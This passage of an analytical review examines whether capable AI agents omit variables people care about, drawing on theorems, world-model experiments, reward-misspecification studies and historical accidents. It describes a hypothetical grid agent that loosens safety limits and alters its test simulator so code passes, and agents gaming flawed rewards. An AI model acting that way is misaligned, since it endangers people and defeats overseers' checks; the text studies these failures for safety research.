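The existence theorems leave open how hard it is to avoid a catastrophic goal. The same three researchers address this in a later paper. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes, and ask how many bits of information about people's preferences the goal must contain to be safe. Their lower bound is

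(1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If p is one in a billion, a designer who describes one good outcome has almost certainly described something unattainable, so the goal has to cover about a billion alternatives. D measures the gap between a safe level of reward and the level a powerful agent would achieve for people by pursuing an arbitrary goal.

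If the safe level is 0.5 and the arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information to specify about preferences, but a modern dataset can hold that much. Marklund and colleagues consider the amount prohibitive because they think specifying even one outcome might take terabytes, which implies a far larger D.

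The proof also assumes that learning how people rate one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one train crash will dislike the next. The paper extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argues that the bound could stay just as large. This argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. That seems wrong for a broad group such as "the trains run and nobody gets hurt", which mixes many attainable outcomes with many unattainable ones. A capable agent could nearly always reach some member of that group, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to D. The result is strongest for preferences full of unrelated exceptions.

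Their account of why capability matters is more persuasive. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, with a goal based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get any code change accepted. A very capable agent would notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. It would loosen the limits and alter the simulator so that the code still passed the tests. Outages would then fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise. This kind of harm comes from competence, so the optimist's claim that capable agents find better abstractions does not help.

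### Hazards that agents and people share

The optimist can reasonably reply that an agent operates in the same world as people. It needs electricity, working machines and usually human labour, so many things that threaten people also threaten its goal. A capable agent will therefore track those things for its own purposes, even if its designers left them out.

Suppose a solar storm could destroy the city's transformers, stopping both the metro and the hospitals. Any good abstraction for the agent's goal will include the storm, because it is relevant to that goal. But the agent and the city may disagree about how much protection to buy. Suppose removing a 1 percent chance of a blackout costs 10. If the agent would give up 500 to avoid the blackout, the protection is worth 5 to it, so it declines. If the city's people would give up 5,000, the protection is worth 50 to them. The agent's interest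 in avoiding a shared hazard also protects people only while it can't protect itself separately. If it can buy generators for the metro alone for 3, it will do that and leave the hospitals exposed.

The reply is much weaker for a hazard that harms only people. Suppose a new brake pad lasts longer, so trains spend less time in the depot, but its dust damages lungs and has no effect on rails, signals or computers. Residents' health is still relevant to the agent's goal while people can detect the harm and act on it, because sick residents will complain, strike or replace the agent. But this gives the agent a reason to track their reaction, not their health itself. If the illness takes twenty years to appear, or if the agent can conceal the cause, its abstraction can leave out the lung damage.

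The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. A commenter in the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that AI systems which industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a by-product. The commenter guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay them by closer to a month than a year and use a minuscule amount of their resources. If that is right, even a slight concern for people might save them, but an agent with no such concern would have no reason to accept any delay.

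Some optimists hope that an AI would preserve people as conservationists preserve other species. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, which warns of human extinction, argues that AI systems will probably have strange desires rather than recognisably human ones. The quality of the agent's world model can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what the agent values. Because the agent shares a world with people, it has reasons to care about power stations and, for a time, about the people who run them.

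### Optimising less

Most of the damage in the budget example came with the last small gain in the proxy, so an obvious precaution is to stop the agent from pursuing that gain. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. This makes any given action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original range. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and q is 1 percent, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, regardless of what the goal omits.

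Suppose the ordinary actions are all possible splits of the city's budget, equally likely, and the agent picks from the tenth that spends most on trains. The proxy then averages 4.55, close to its maximum of about 4.61. True utility averages 5.86, worse than the 7.82 of an even split but far better than a maximiser would achieve.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any amount of information about people's preferences, however small, there is a goal containing that much information and a level of optimisation that together do better than acting without any information. The theorem doesn't identify the right level, so a designer would have to find it by trial.

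The other proposals rely on people to correct the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot can keep improving people's lives if those people regularly update its proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. The robot must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly enough for people to respond. Neth's "chill optimization" requires less of people, who only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse and stop the agent when they get worse. This suits harms that build up gradually, such as declining content on a website, but it would not help with brake dust that takes twenty years to make anyone ill.

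A quantilizer avoids that difficulty because nobody has to notice the harm or know which variable the goal left out. But it needs ordinary actions to draw on that are mostly safe. People have run metros for more than a century, so a designer could find plenty for a timetable. For a task nobody has attempted, such as dimming sunlight over a continent, there may be none.

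## Experiments on what people and trained models leave out

Experiments are needed to find out what people and trained networks actually ignore, since theorems can only describe what an ideal agent could safely ignore. The studies so far suggest that people are good at picking out the few variables a plan needs. Trained networks can predict almost perfectly and still leave out variables that matter once the task changes.

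### Planning a route through a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked people to move a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a start, a goal, a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven blue obstacles. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked participants how aware of each they had been.

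They compared the answers with what an ideal planner would do if keeping things in mind had a cost. Such a planner can take any subset c of the obstacles into account, which gives 2⁷ or 128 possible versions of the maze. Each version has the value

U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified maze, U measures how well that plan works in the real one, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the subset. Every step costs 1, and so does every obstacle the planner keeps in mind. If ignoring an obstacle would add four steps to the journey, it is worth including. If the plan would be the same without it, it isn't. Some obstacles far from the best route are worth including, for example because they block a passage that would otherwise look shorter.

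In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes, with 84 obstacles in total. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the ideal planner would include. The researchers divided the obstacles by whether the planner would probably include them, and separately by whether people's awareness of them was high or low. The two divisions had a correlation of about 0.52, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Ho and colleagues' claim that people balance simplicity and usefulness optimally seems a little strong for a correlation of this size, although some of the mismatch may be noise in people's ratings.

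A stricter test measured people's memory of the obstacles instead of relying on reports of their own awareness. The obstacles vanished from the screen once the participant started to move, so she had to plan beforehand. Afterwards she had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The 78 people who took this test were more accurate and more confident about the obstacles that the ideal planner would have included.

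Planning itself seems to have affected which obstacles people took in, apart from any tendency to remember what catches the eye or what they pass on the way. To test this, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 other people, who only had to watch for a red dot, and had another 80 follow a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. Neither group had to plan. Even after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, the ideal planner's choices still helped to predict what the original participants remembered.

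This supports the optimists, since people quickly discarded much of the problem and mostly kept the parts they needed. But Ho and colleagues don't explain how people find a good simplification without trying every option. Their program found the best subset of obstacles by planning with each of the 128 subsets and testing each plan in the real maze, which is more work than solving the maze with every obstacle included.

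*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which a person begins to simulate what will happen, looks where the simulation is heading, and adds the objects she finds there. The simulation only ever includes a small share of the objects but still makes useful predictions. This method takes little computation to find what matters along an expected path. It would presumably work less well for things that affect the outcome from places the simulation never leads her to look.

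The obstacles in Ho's mazes didn't move while people planned around them, so the experiments didn't test whether people notice a change in something they have ignored. The memory results suggest that many people would miss it, because someone who can't remember where an obstacle was can't tell that it has moved. If it moved into their path, they would bump into it and plan again. That does little harm in a maze, but discovering that a tunnel floods by going into it could be dangerous.

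The obstacles that people ignored were also in full view. The experiments show that people can choose well among variables they can see, which is different from thinking of one that isn't on the screen.

### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on a similar navigation problem. Each network learned to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its starting point, its destination and the turns so far. The training data included no map of the streets, which had 4,580 intersections.

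One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the turns the three networks predicted were legal. The first network found the true shortest route on 97 percent of journeys it had not seen before.

Legal turns are weaker evidence than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because a move is legal unless its column is full. The program doesn't track column height, the only variable in the game, but it would take a very long test to notice this.

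A better test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A network that tracks the taxi's location should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on random walks did so about half the time, and the other two did so at most 10 percent of the time.

The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to find its way from there.

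| The network learned from | Valid routes with no detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance per turn | 75% chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| altered shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged a little under 40 turns. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides that long would include at least one detour. Nearly a third of the first network's rides failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected rides fail.

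A driver who always takes the best route never learns the rest of the city. The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when researchers forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificially generated games still made legal moves almost always. An agent that learns only from experts may therefore have a narrower model than one that has also seen clumsy or pointless behaviour. More varied data help with situations that are easy to generate, such as wrong turns, but much less with events that a random walk would almost never produce.

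Language models showed a similar gap in puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave it enough information. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed usually differed between the two sets. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the results show that a model can succeed at a task without keeping track of the situation consistently.

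One technical objection to the tests is that they depend on a probability threshold. A network gives almost every turn some probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to decide how much counts as allowing it. They chose 1 percent and also tried other thresholds. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a method that doesn't need them. The results on detours are less open to this objection, because checking whether a route follows real streets doesn't require a threshold.

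### A faithful map that the network failed to use

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The result had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed above other streets. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activity whenever the taxi was there, and used the resulting pattern to identify the taxi's position on new rides. The method was right at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of the intersections. They then changed the activity so that it indicated a different intersection next to the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the network usually chose the turn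 that would have been correct from the new position, so it was using the position information to choose turns.

They attribute the illegal turns to overlap between the patterns for thousands of intersections, which share a small part of the network's activity. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then picks a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal weakens sharply when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up only 0.1 percent of those in training, compared with 5.4 percent in the test that had produced the strange map.

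By this account, the network had the right variable but did not use it reliably. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, which cut the share of test rides with an illegal turn from 8.5 to 2.7 percent. In a harder test with deliberately awkward detours, success rose only from 63 to 72 percent, so about three-quarters of the failures remained.

Training had also limited the damage from such mistakes. Intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns, so when the network confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal. The theorems on merging states similarly allow an agent to ignore differences that don't affect its choices. But this similarity between patterns protects only against illegal turns. Nothing in the training made the network more likely to distinguish two intersections when confusing them would be especially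 harmful.

The rebuttal covers only the network that learned from random walks. By the same measure, the network that learned from shortest routes represented 12.7 percent of intersections well, and the one that learned from altered routes represented 17.1 percent. Both encoded the direction of the destination, which helps on an ordinary ride but isn't enough to work out which street a diverted taxi is on. These two networks still seem to predict well without a good map.

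Vafa and colleagues had reported an apparently better result for the first of these networks. A simple formula could recover the current intersection from it in 91 percent of examples. But an average over examples counts a busy intersection many times, whereas Beckmann and colleagues counted each intersection once and also used a different method to recover the position. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee that a network represents the quiet parts of the city accurately.

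A much smaller network trained on random walks had an equally good map by the first measure and confused intersections about a third as often as the large one, so size did not solve the problem. Changing what the network learned to predict helped more. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Its routes implied a map more consistent with the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found that a small network trained this way confused intersections about a sixth as often as the large network.

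Optimists and critics can both cite these results. Behavioural tests had underestimated what the random-walk network had learned, so outsiders can overstate what a model lacks. But the network failed mainly in circumstances it had rarely encountered, as critics would expect, even though it had a correct map.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how a good predictor handles a new task. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. On new solar systems, its predictions of the planets' positions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

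The simulation followed Newton's law, which makes the force between a star and a planet proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network some examples of true forces and trained it further to predict the rest. It did badly. They then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a number that depended on a single mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led them to Newton's law every time.

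The network did not need to know about forces for its original task. Kepler predicted the planets' paths from geometry decades before Newton explained them with forces. So the network had missed almost nothing that its first goal required. This omission became a problem when the goal changed, and a general agent's goals change all the time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of initially random numbers, so neighbouring positions started out no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud of points. A network that represents distances inaccurately has little chance of learning a law that depends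 on them.

In a simpler experiment with a single oscillating coordinate, they measured how well a model learned a spatial map. The map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. By their fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Making the internal representation larger soon stopped improving the map.

Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. The network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces, because it could no longer extend a curve through a long history and had to compute the next position from the current state.

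This counters the claim that such networks can't learn the deeper variable. It also shows that a network can predict accurately without finding it, since ellipses work very well for a lone planet. Ellipses would start to fail if another massive body passed close by, which the first simulation left out. The researchers knew which law they were looking for, so they could tell when the network had found only ellipses. If the law had been unknown, they would have had accurate predictions and no obvious reason to change the design.

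### Whether different networks leave out the same things

The convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis has a counterpart for neural networks, the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Jeen contrasts this counterpart with the big world hypothesis. Hägele and colleagues cite the 2024 work and two studies from 2025 as evidence that larger and more capable models become more alike in how they represent things and in the errors they make.

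The similarity of two networks' errors matters more for this dispute than the similarity of their concepts. Their agreement can reassure a supervisor if both have found the truth, but if they also make the same mistakes, the second is a poor check on the first. One of the two 2025 studies, by Goel and colleagues, is titled *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*.

Vafa and colleagues' second paper gives a clear example of different networks omitting the same thing. They trained networks of five designs on Othello games, and each network predicted legal moves most of the time. The researchers then gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, showed a network a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled others. Repeating this many times revealed which positions the network tended to label alike.

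All five designs tended to group different boards together when they allowed the same next moves. When the transformer was trained on games, its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62, while its score for treating identical boards alike stayed at about 0.7. A network trained to reconstruct the board often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

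That grouping is a sensible abstraction for predicting legal moves, but it discards information a player would need to answer other questions, such as which side has more pieces. Networks that distinguished the boards better also did better when the researchers trained them on such questions. Genuine convergence can therefore give false reassurance, because five networks that agree about every legal move may all have discarded information about the same pieces.

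The taxi networks show that convergence also depends on data. All three learned from the same city, but the one trained on random walks represented nearly every intersection, while the others represented few. Even if the networks would eventually converge, performing well on ordinary rides is not enough to make them do so.

Similarity measurements can also miss rare details. Suppose researchers compare two networks on 10,000 samples of city water and score each sample from 0 to 1 for how similarly the networks represent it. One sample contains a dangerous contaminant that only one network can detect. If the other 9,999 samples each score 1, the average is at least 0.9999. To find out whether both networks can detect the contaminant, the researchers would have to test that ability specifically, so they would need to know that the contaminant exists.

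### More capable agents with a flawed reward

Better prediction doesn't help people if an agent's goal omits what they care about, as the theorems on proxy goals show. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by giving agents rewards that differed slightly from what a designer wanted. They built nine such rewards for an Atari game and simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment. They varied the agents' abilities, mainly by making their networks larger, and measured both the flawed reward and the true one.

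In one simulation, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Small networks let the cars join, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger networks stopped them on the slip road. Suppose there are twenty cars, and letting one join slows all of them to 17 metres per second. If the agent stops that car instead, its passenger never arrives, but the other nineteen continue at 20 and the average is 19, which earns a higher reward.

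The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the agents became more capable. In four of these, it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so a supervisor who had watched the smaller agents improve would have had little warning.

The type of flaw seems to have mattered. Four of the nine rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to a fall. The other five measured something different from what the designer wanted or covered only part of the road network, and four of them led to a fall. This fits the theoretical results, in which moderate weighting errors did much less harm than leaving something out. However, the researchers designed the cases themselves, and nine are too few to establish a general rate.

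Giving the agent better information didn't help either. In the epidemic simulation, an agent set the level of social distancing for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Its reward included public health and the economy but left out the political damage from restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before people could see signs of an outbreak. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but might have provoked public anger. With more random testing, which gave the agent a clearer picture of the epidemic, it earned about the same flawed reward and slightly less of the true one.

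The Atari game gave a more encouraging result. The designer wanted a high score, but the agent was rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, and they scored more points because the game also awards points for distance. A capable agent with a flawed goal can therefore serve people well if its goal and theirs require the same things.

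Pan and colleagues measured what the agents did, not what they could predict. The motorway agent's reward would have led it to stop the cars whether it could predict the waiting passengers' delay perfectly or not at all. The experiments therefore don't show whether stronger agents predict more side effects, but they do show that predicting them wouldn't have been enough to prevent them. The experiments are also old for the field, and the agents were small networks with no information about anything outside their simulations.

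### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

The motorway agent's mistake was consistent. Hägele and colleagues asked how much of the error of more modern systems is like this, in the study that found less predictable behaviour when language models reasoned for longer. They divided a model's error into a part that repeats from one attempt to the next and a part that doesn't:

error = bias² + variance.

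The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors have no consistent direction scores 1.

The researchers generally asked each question at least 30 times. The questions came from tests of science, general knowledge and attitudes relevant to safety, and the models also had to repair software. Long reasoning might go with inconsistency only because hard questions need more reasoning. To check this, they split the attempts at each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although they were about as accurate. Raising the reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer on every attempt, had a far smaller effect and usually made the model slightly more consistent.

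In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On those questions, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance became a larger share of a smaller total error. For example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.2, and a large one has 0.1 for each. The large model has half the variance, but variance makes up 50 percent of its error, compared with 40 percent for the small model.

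Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to imitate a simple method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their ability to head for the right point improved faster than their ability to keep to a steady path. This could be evidence that capability removes systematic mistakes first, but the researchers think that none of their tasks had a seriously flawed goal. They worry that if the training goal is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as greater capability reduced the other sources of error. Pan's motorway agent fits this description.

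Failing to represent a variable tends to bias an agent's decisions, but if the agent has the variable and uses it only sometimes, its decisions can vary between attempts. Suppose a metro agent is deciding whether to run trains after heavy rain, and it has access to a log that shows a failing pump. If it checks the log on only some attempts, its decisions will vary. Inconsistency can therefore be a sign of an unused variable, though it can also come from noise in the reasoning.

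The taxi network may be an example. It had a correct map, but its internal noise grew with the number of moves, and on long rides it sometimes failed to track its location. Hägele and colleagues likewise expect variance to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. The two studies concern very different systems, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

Combining several attempts can reduce variance. In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini answered each of a set of science questions 320 times, and the answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging 32 answers removed about 97 percent of it, but bias stayed the same.

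Averaging can even hide a warning. If the metro agent finds the fault by consulting the pump log on one attempt in five, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of finding it at least once, but a majority vote would almost always reject that finding. A supervisor who investigated every dissenting answer would usually catch the problem, but would also investigate many false alarms.

Hägele and colleagues add that combining attempts is impractical once an agent is acting in the world, because it usually can't go back and try again. It could still rehearse an important decision several times before acting. Rehearsing would help with the pump, which the agent sometimes remembers to check, but not with groundwater it has never heard of.

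## Accidents caused by variables that experts left out

Accidents can reveal variables that no experimenter would have thought to test. Aviation, nuclear testing and atmospheric chemistry each have a well-documented case in which competent people left out of their model something that turned out to matter a great deal. Some of the missing information was already on file, and some had never been measured.

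### The cabin roof of a Boeing 737

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant to her death. The pilots landed the plane, and the other 94 people aboard survived, eight of them with serious injuries.

The designers of the 737 assumed that any rupture of the cabin would be small. They divided its thin aluminium skin into panels about ten inches across, bordered by reinforcing strips called tear straps. They expected a growing crack to change direction when it reached a strap, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out gently. The design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches.

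Engineers had good evidence for this belief, as the sociologist Downer (2010) emphasises in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. When they drove blades through pressurised sections of fuselage, the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they intended an aircraft to make, and found no major cracks. The aircraft that failed had made 89,680 flights, according to *Boeing 737-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. That was more than the designers had intended but far fewer than the test had simulated.

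The test used a new fuselage, with adhesive holding its overlapping sheets of skin firmly together, so it did not cover the effects of age, salt air or failing adhesive. The accident aircraft was 19 years old. Its adhesive had partly failed, and salt water had seeped in. The rivets then carried loads that the adhesive should have carried, and tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that inspectors would find them long before any reached 40 inches. Instead, a row of them joined very quickly into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

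Boeing later studied how small cracks act together. Maclin's *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure* describes two tests on similar 737 joints. The first joint, which had one long crack, held until the crack was about 40 inches long and then flapped safely. The second, which also had small saw cuts at the rivet holes, held until its crack was 20 inches long and then burst. But when Boeing pressure-cycled a retired 737 fuselage until it cracked naturally, the cracks grew unevenly, as they usually do, and the skin flapped safely. More tests of the ordinary kind would therefore probably have strengthened the false belief.

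There had been many warnings. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970 and loose tear straps since 1974, and by 1987 inspectors had seen cracks at four joints on aircraft in service. Boeing recommended inspecting all the joints of this kind, but the FAA ordered inspections of only two, and the joint that failed was not one of them. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, pointed out that the airline had once found a 7.5-inch crack at that same joint on another of its 737s. Boeing had also assessed the airline's maintenance but would discuss the findings only with the airline, not with the FAA's inspector. A passenger noticed a crack as she boarded but told nobody.

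The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* lists the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. One of the airline's mistakes was to count flight hours rather than flights. It scheduled a major inspection every 15,000 flight hours, when Boeing recommended one every 20,000, so it appeared cautious. But its flights were very short, and it made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed. Pressurising the cabin for each flight is the main cause of cracks in the skin. Measured in flights, the airline's interval was about 50 percent longer than Boeing's. The airline had the number of flights in its records but didn't use it to set the interval.

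A good inspector could have prevented this accident without knowing why tear straps sometimes fail, because a crack needs repair either way. But the false belief had also led to fewer inspections. According to the FAA's account, a special inspection programme for older aircraft left out the thin fuselage skin on the grounds that damage there would flap open and be obvious. Where people looked therefore depended on the engineers' model of how the skin would fail, which illustrates the critics' point about judging relevance with a model one already has.

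### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, one of lithium's two forms, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers counted on the lithium-6 and treated the other form, lithium-7, as practically inert. Lithium-6 made up only 40 percent of the lithium, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The bomb yielded 15 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), while the predicted yield was 5 to 6 megatons according to *Castle Bravo* and 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

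The designers had some reason to ignore lithium-7, because it produces no tritium when it absorbs a slow neutron. A fast neutron can split it, however:

⁷Li + n → ³H + ⁴He + n.

The reaction makes tritium (³H) and releases a neutron that can hit another nucleus. The fusion of deuterium and tritium produces very fast neutrons, so the bomb created the conditions in which lithium-7 reacts. The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* calls the result a "tritium bonus". Harold Agnew, a physicist at the test who later directed Los Alamos, told the historian Richard Rhodes that the group measuring lithium's reactions had used a technique that missed this one. If so, physicists could have found the reaction before the test, but only by making a new measurement.

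Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reject the usual account that the unexpected yield caused the radioactive fallout on inhabited islands. They agree that the yield was far above the best estimate. But the scientists running the test had also asked for an upper limit for safety planning, and 15 megatons was within what the designers thought possible. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft should stay, and this may have saved lives. The safety margin therefore covered the error about lithium-7, at least for the people close to the explosion.

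Despite the margin, about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Other tests in the same series suggest that the yield was only part of the reason. The doses here are what a person would have received by staying outdoors the whole time on Rongelap, an atoll about 125 miles from the Bravo site.

| Test | Yield in megatons | Site of the explosion | Dose on Rongelap in roentgens |
|---|---|---|---|
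| Bravo | 15 | coral reef | 180 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | barge in the lagoon | 1.7 |
| Union | 6.9 | barge in the lagoon | 3.4 |
| Koon | 0.11 | island | 6 |

Yankee was nearly as powerful as Bravo but produced less than a hundredth of the dose. Koon produced more than three times Yankee's dose, though it was less than a hundredth as powerful. The winds differed between tests, so this is not a controlled comparison, but anyone who knew only the yields would have ranked the doses badly.

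Kunkle and Ristvet think the most important factor was how soon the debris fell from the stratosphere. Bravo threw up pulverised reef, and its large solid particles fell quickly, reaching the islands within hours. Planners had reason to expect the debris to stay up. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had remained in the stratosphere for months. Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, had left surprisingly little measurable fallout, and most of its debris seemed to have dispersed at great height.

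Nobody could have measured in advance how fallout from such a large explosion on a reef would behave, but a careful planner could have noticed that expectations about it rested heavily on one test with a puzzling result. Before Mike, the authorities had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. Before Bravo, their policy was to avoid evacuations if they could, because budgets had been cut and Mike's fallout had seemed harmless. That policy rested partly on a judgment about facts and partly on a judgment about how much expense the islanders' safety was worth.

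Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the agency that published the history, so both had ties to the institutions behind the test. A sceptical reader may find them generous to the forecasters, but the doses from the other tests still support their main point.

### Chlorine and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, began replacing poisonous or flammable gases as refrigerator coolants around 1930. They were harmless to breathe, did not burn and reacted with so little that chemists had good reason to call them inert. In 1973 James Lovelock and two colleagues reported traces of one CFC in the air over the Atlantic, at tens of parts per trillion, and wrote that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard."

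A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the molecules would eventually go. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which attack ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Experts who judged chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) safe as refrigerants left out the ultraviolet light in the stratosphere, which breaks CFC molecules apart and releases chlorine. The reactions that destroy ozone leave the chlorine atom free again, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

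Molina and Rowland worked out the danger to ozone without observing any loss of it. Chemists had known since the 1930s that chlorine speeds up the destruction of ozone in the laboratory, and the rest followed from measurements of light absorption and reaction rates. Their main contribution was to ask what eventually happens to an apparently harmless gas. Someone who had asked the same question much earlier could probably have seen at least the outline of the danger.

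Researchers then built models of how much ozone the chlorine would destroy. The models included reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles. This also seemed reasonable, because the stratosphere is very dry and has few clouds, and most of its chlorine is held in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that barely react with each other as gases. In 1979, a committee of the US National Research Council estimated that continued emissions would eventually reduce the world's ozone by about 16 percent. As the models improved on the chemistry they included, later committees lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

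In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay in October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed an explanation the following year. In the dark polar winter, the two chlorine compounds meet on the surfaces of cloud particles and react there:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃.

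When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which destroy the ozone within weeks. Laboratory measurements and research flights supported this in 1987.

The one-third loss of ozone observed over Halley Bay is not directly comparable to the forecast loss of 2 to 4 percent, because the forecast was a global average many decades ahead and the observation came from one region in one season. But the models contained nothing that would have produced such a large loss anywhere.

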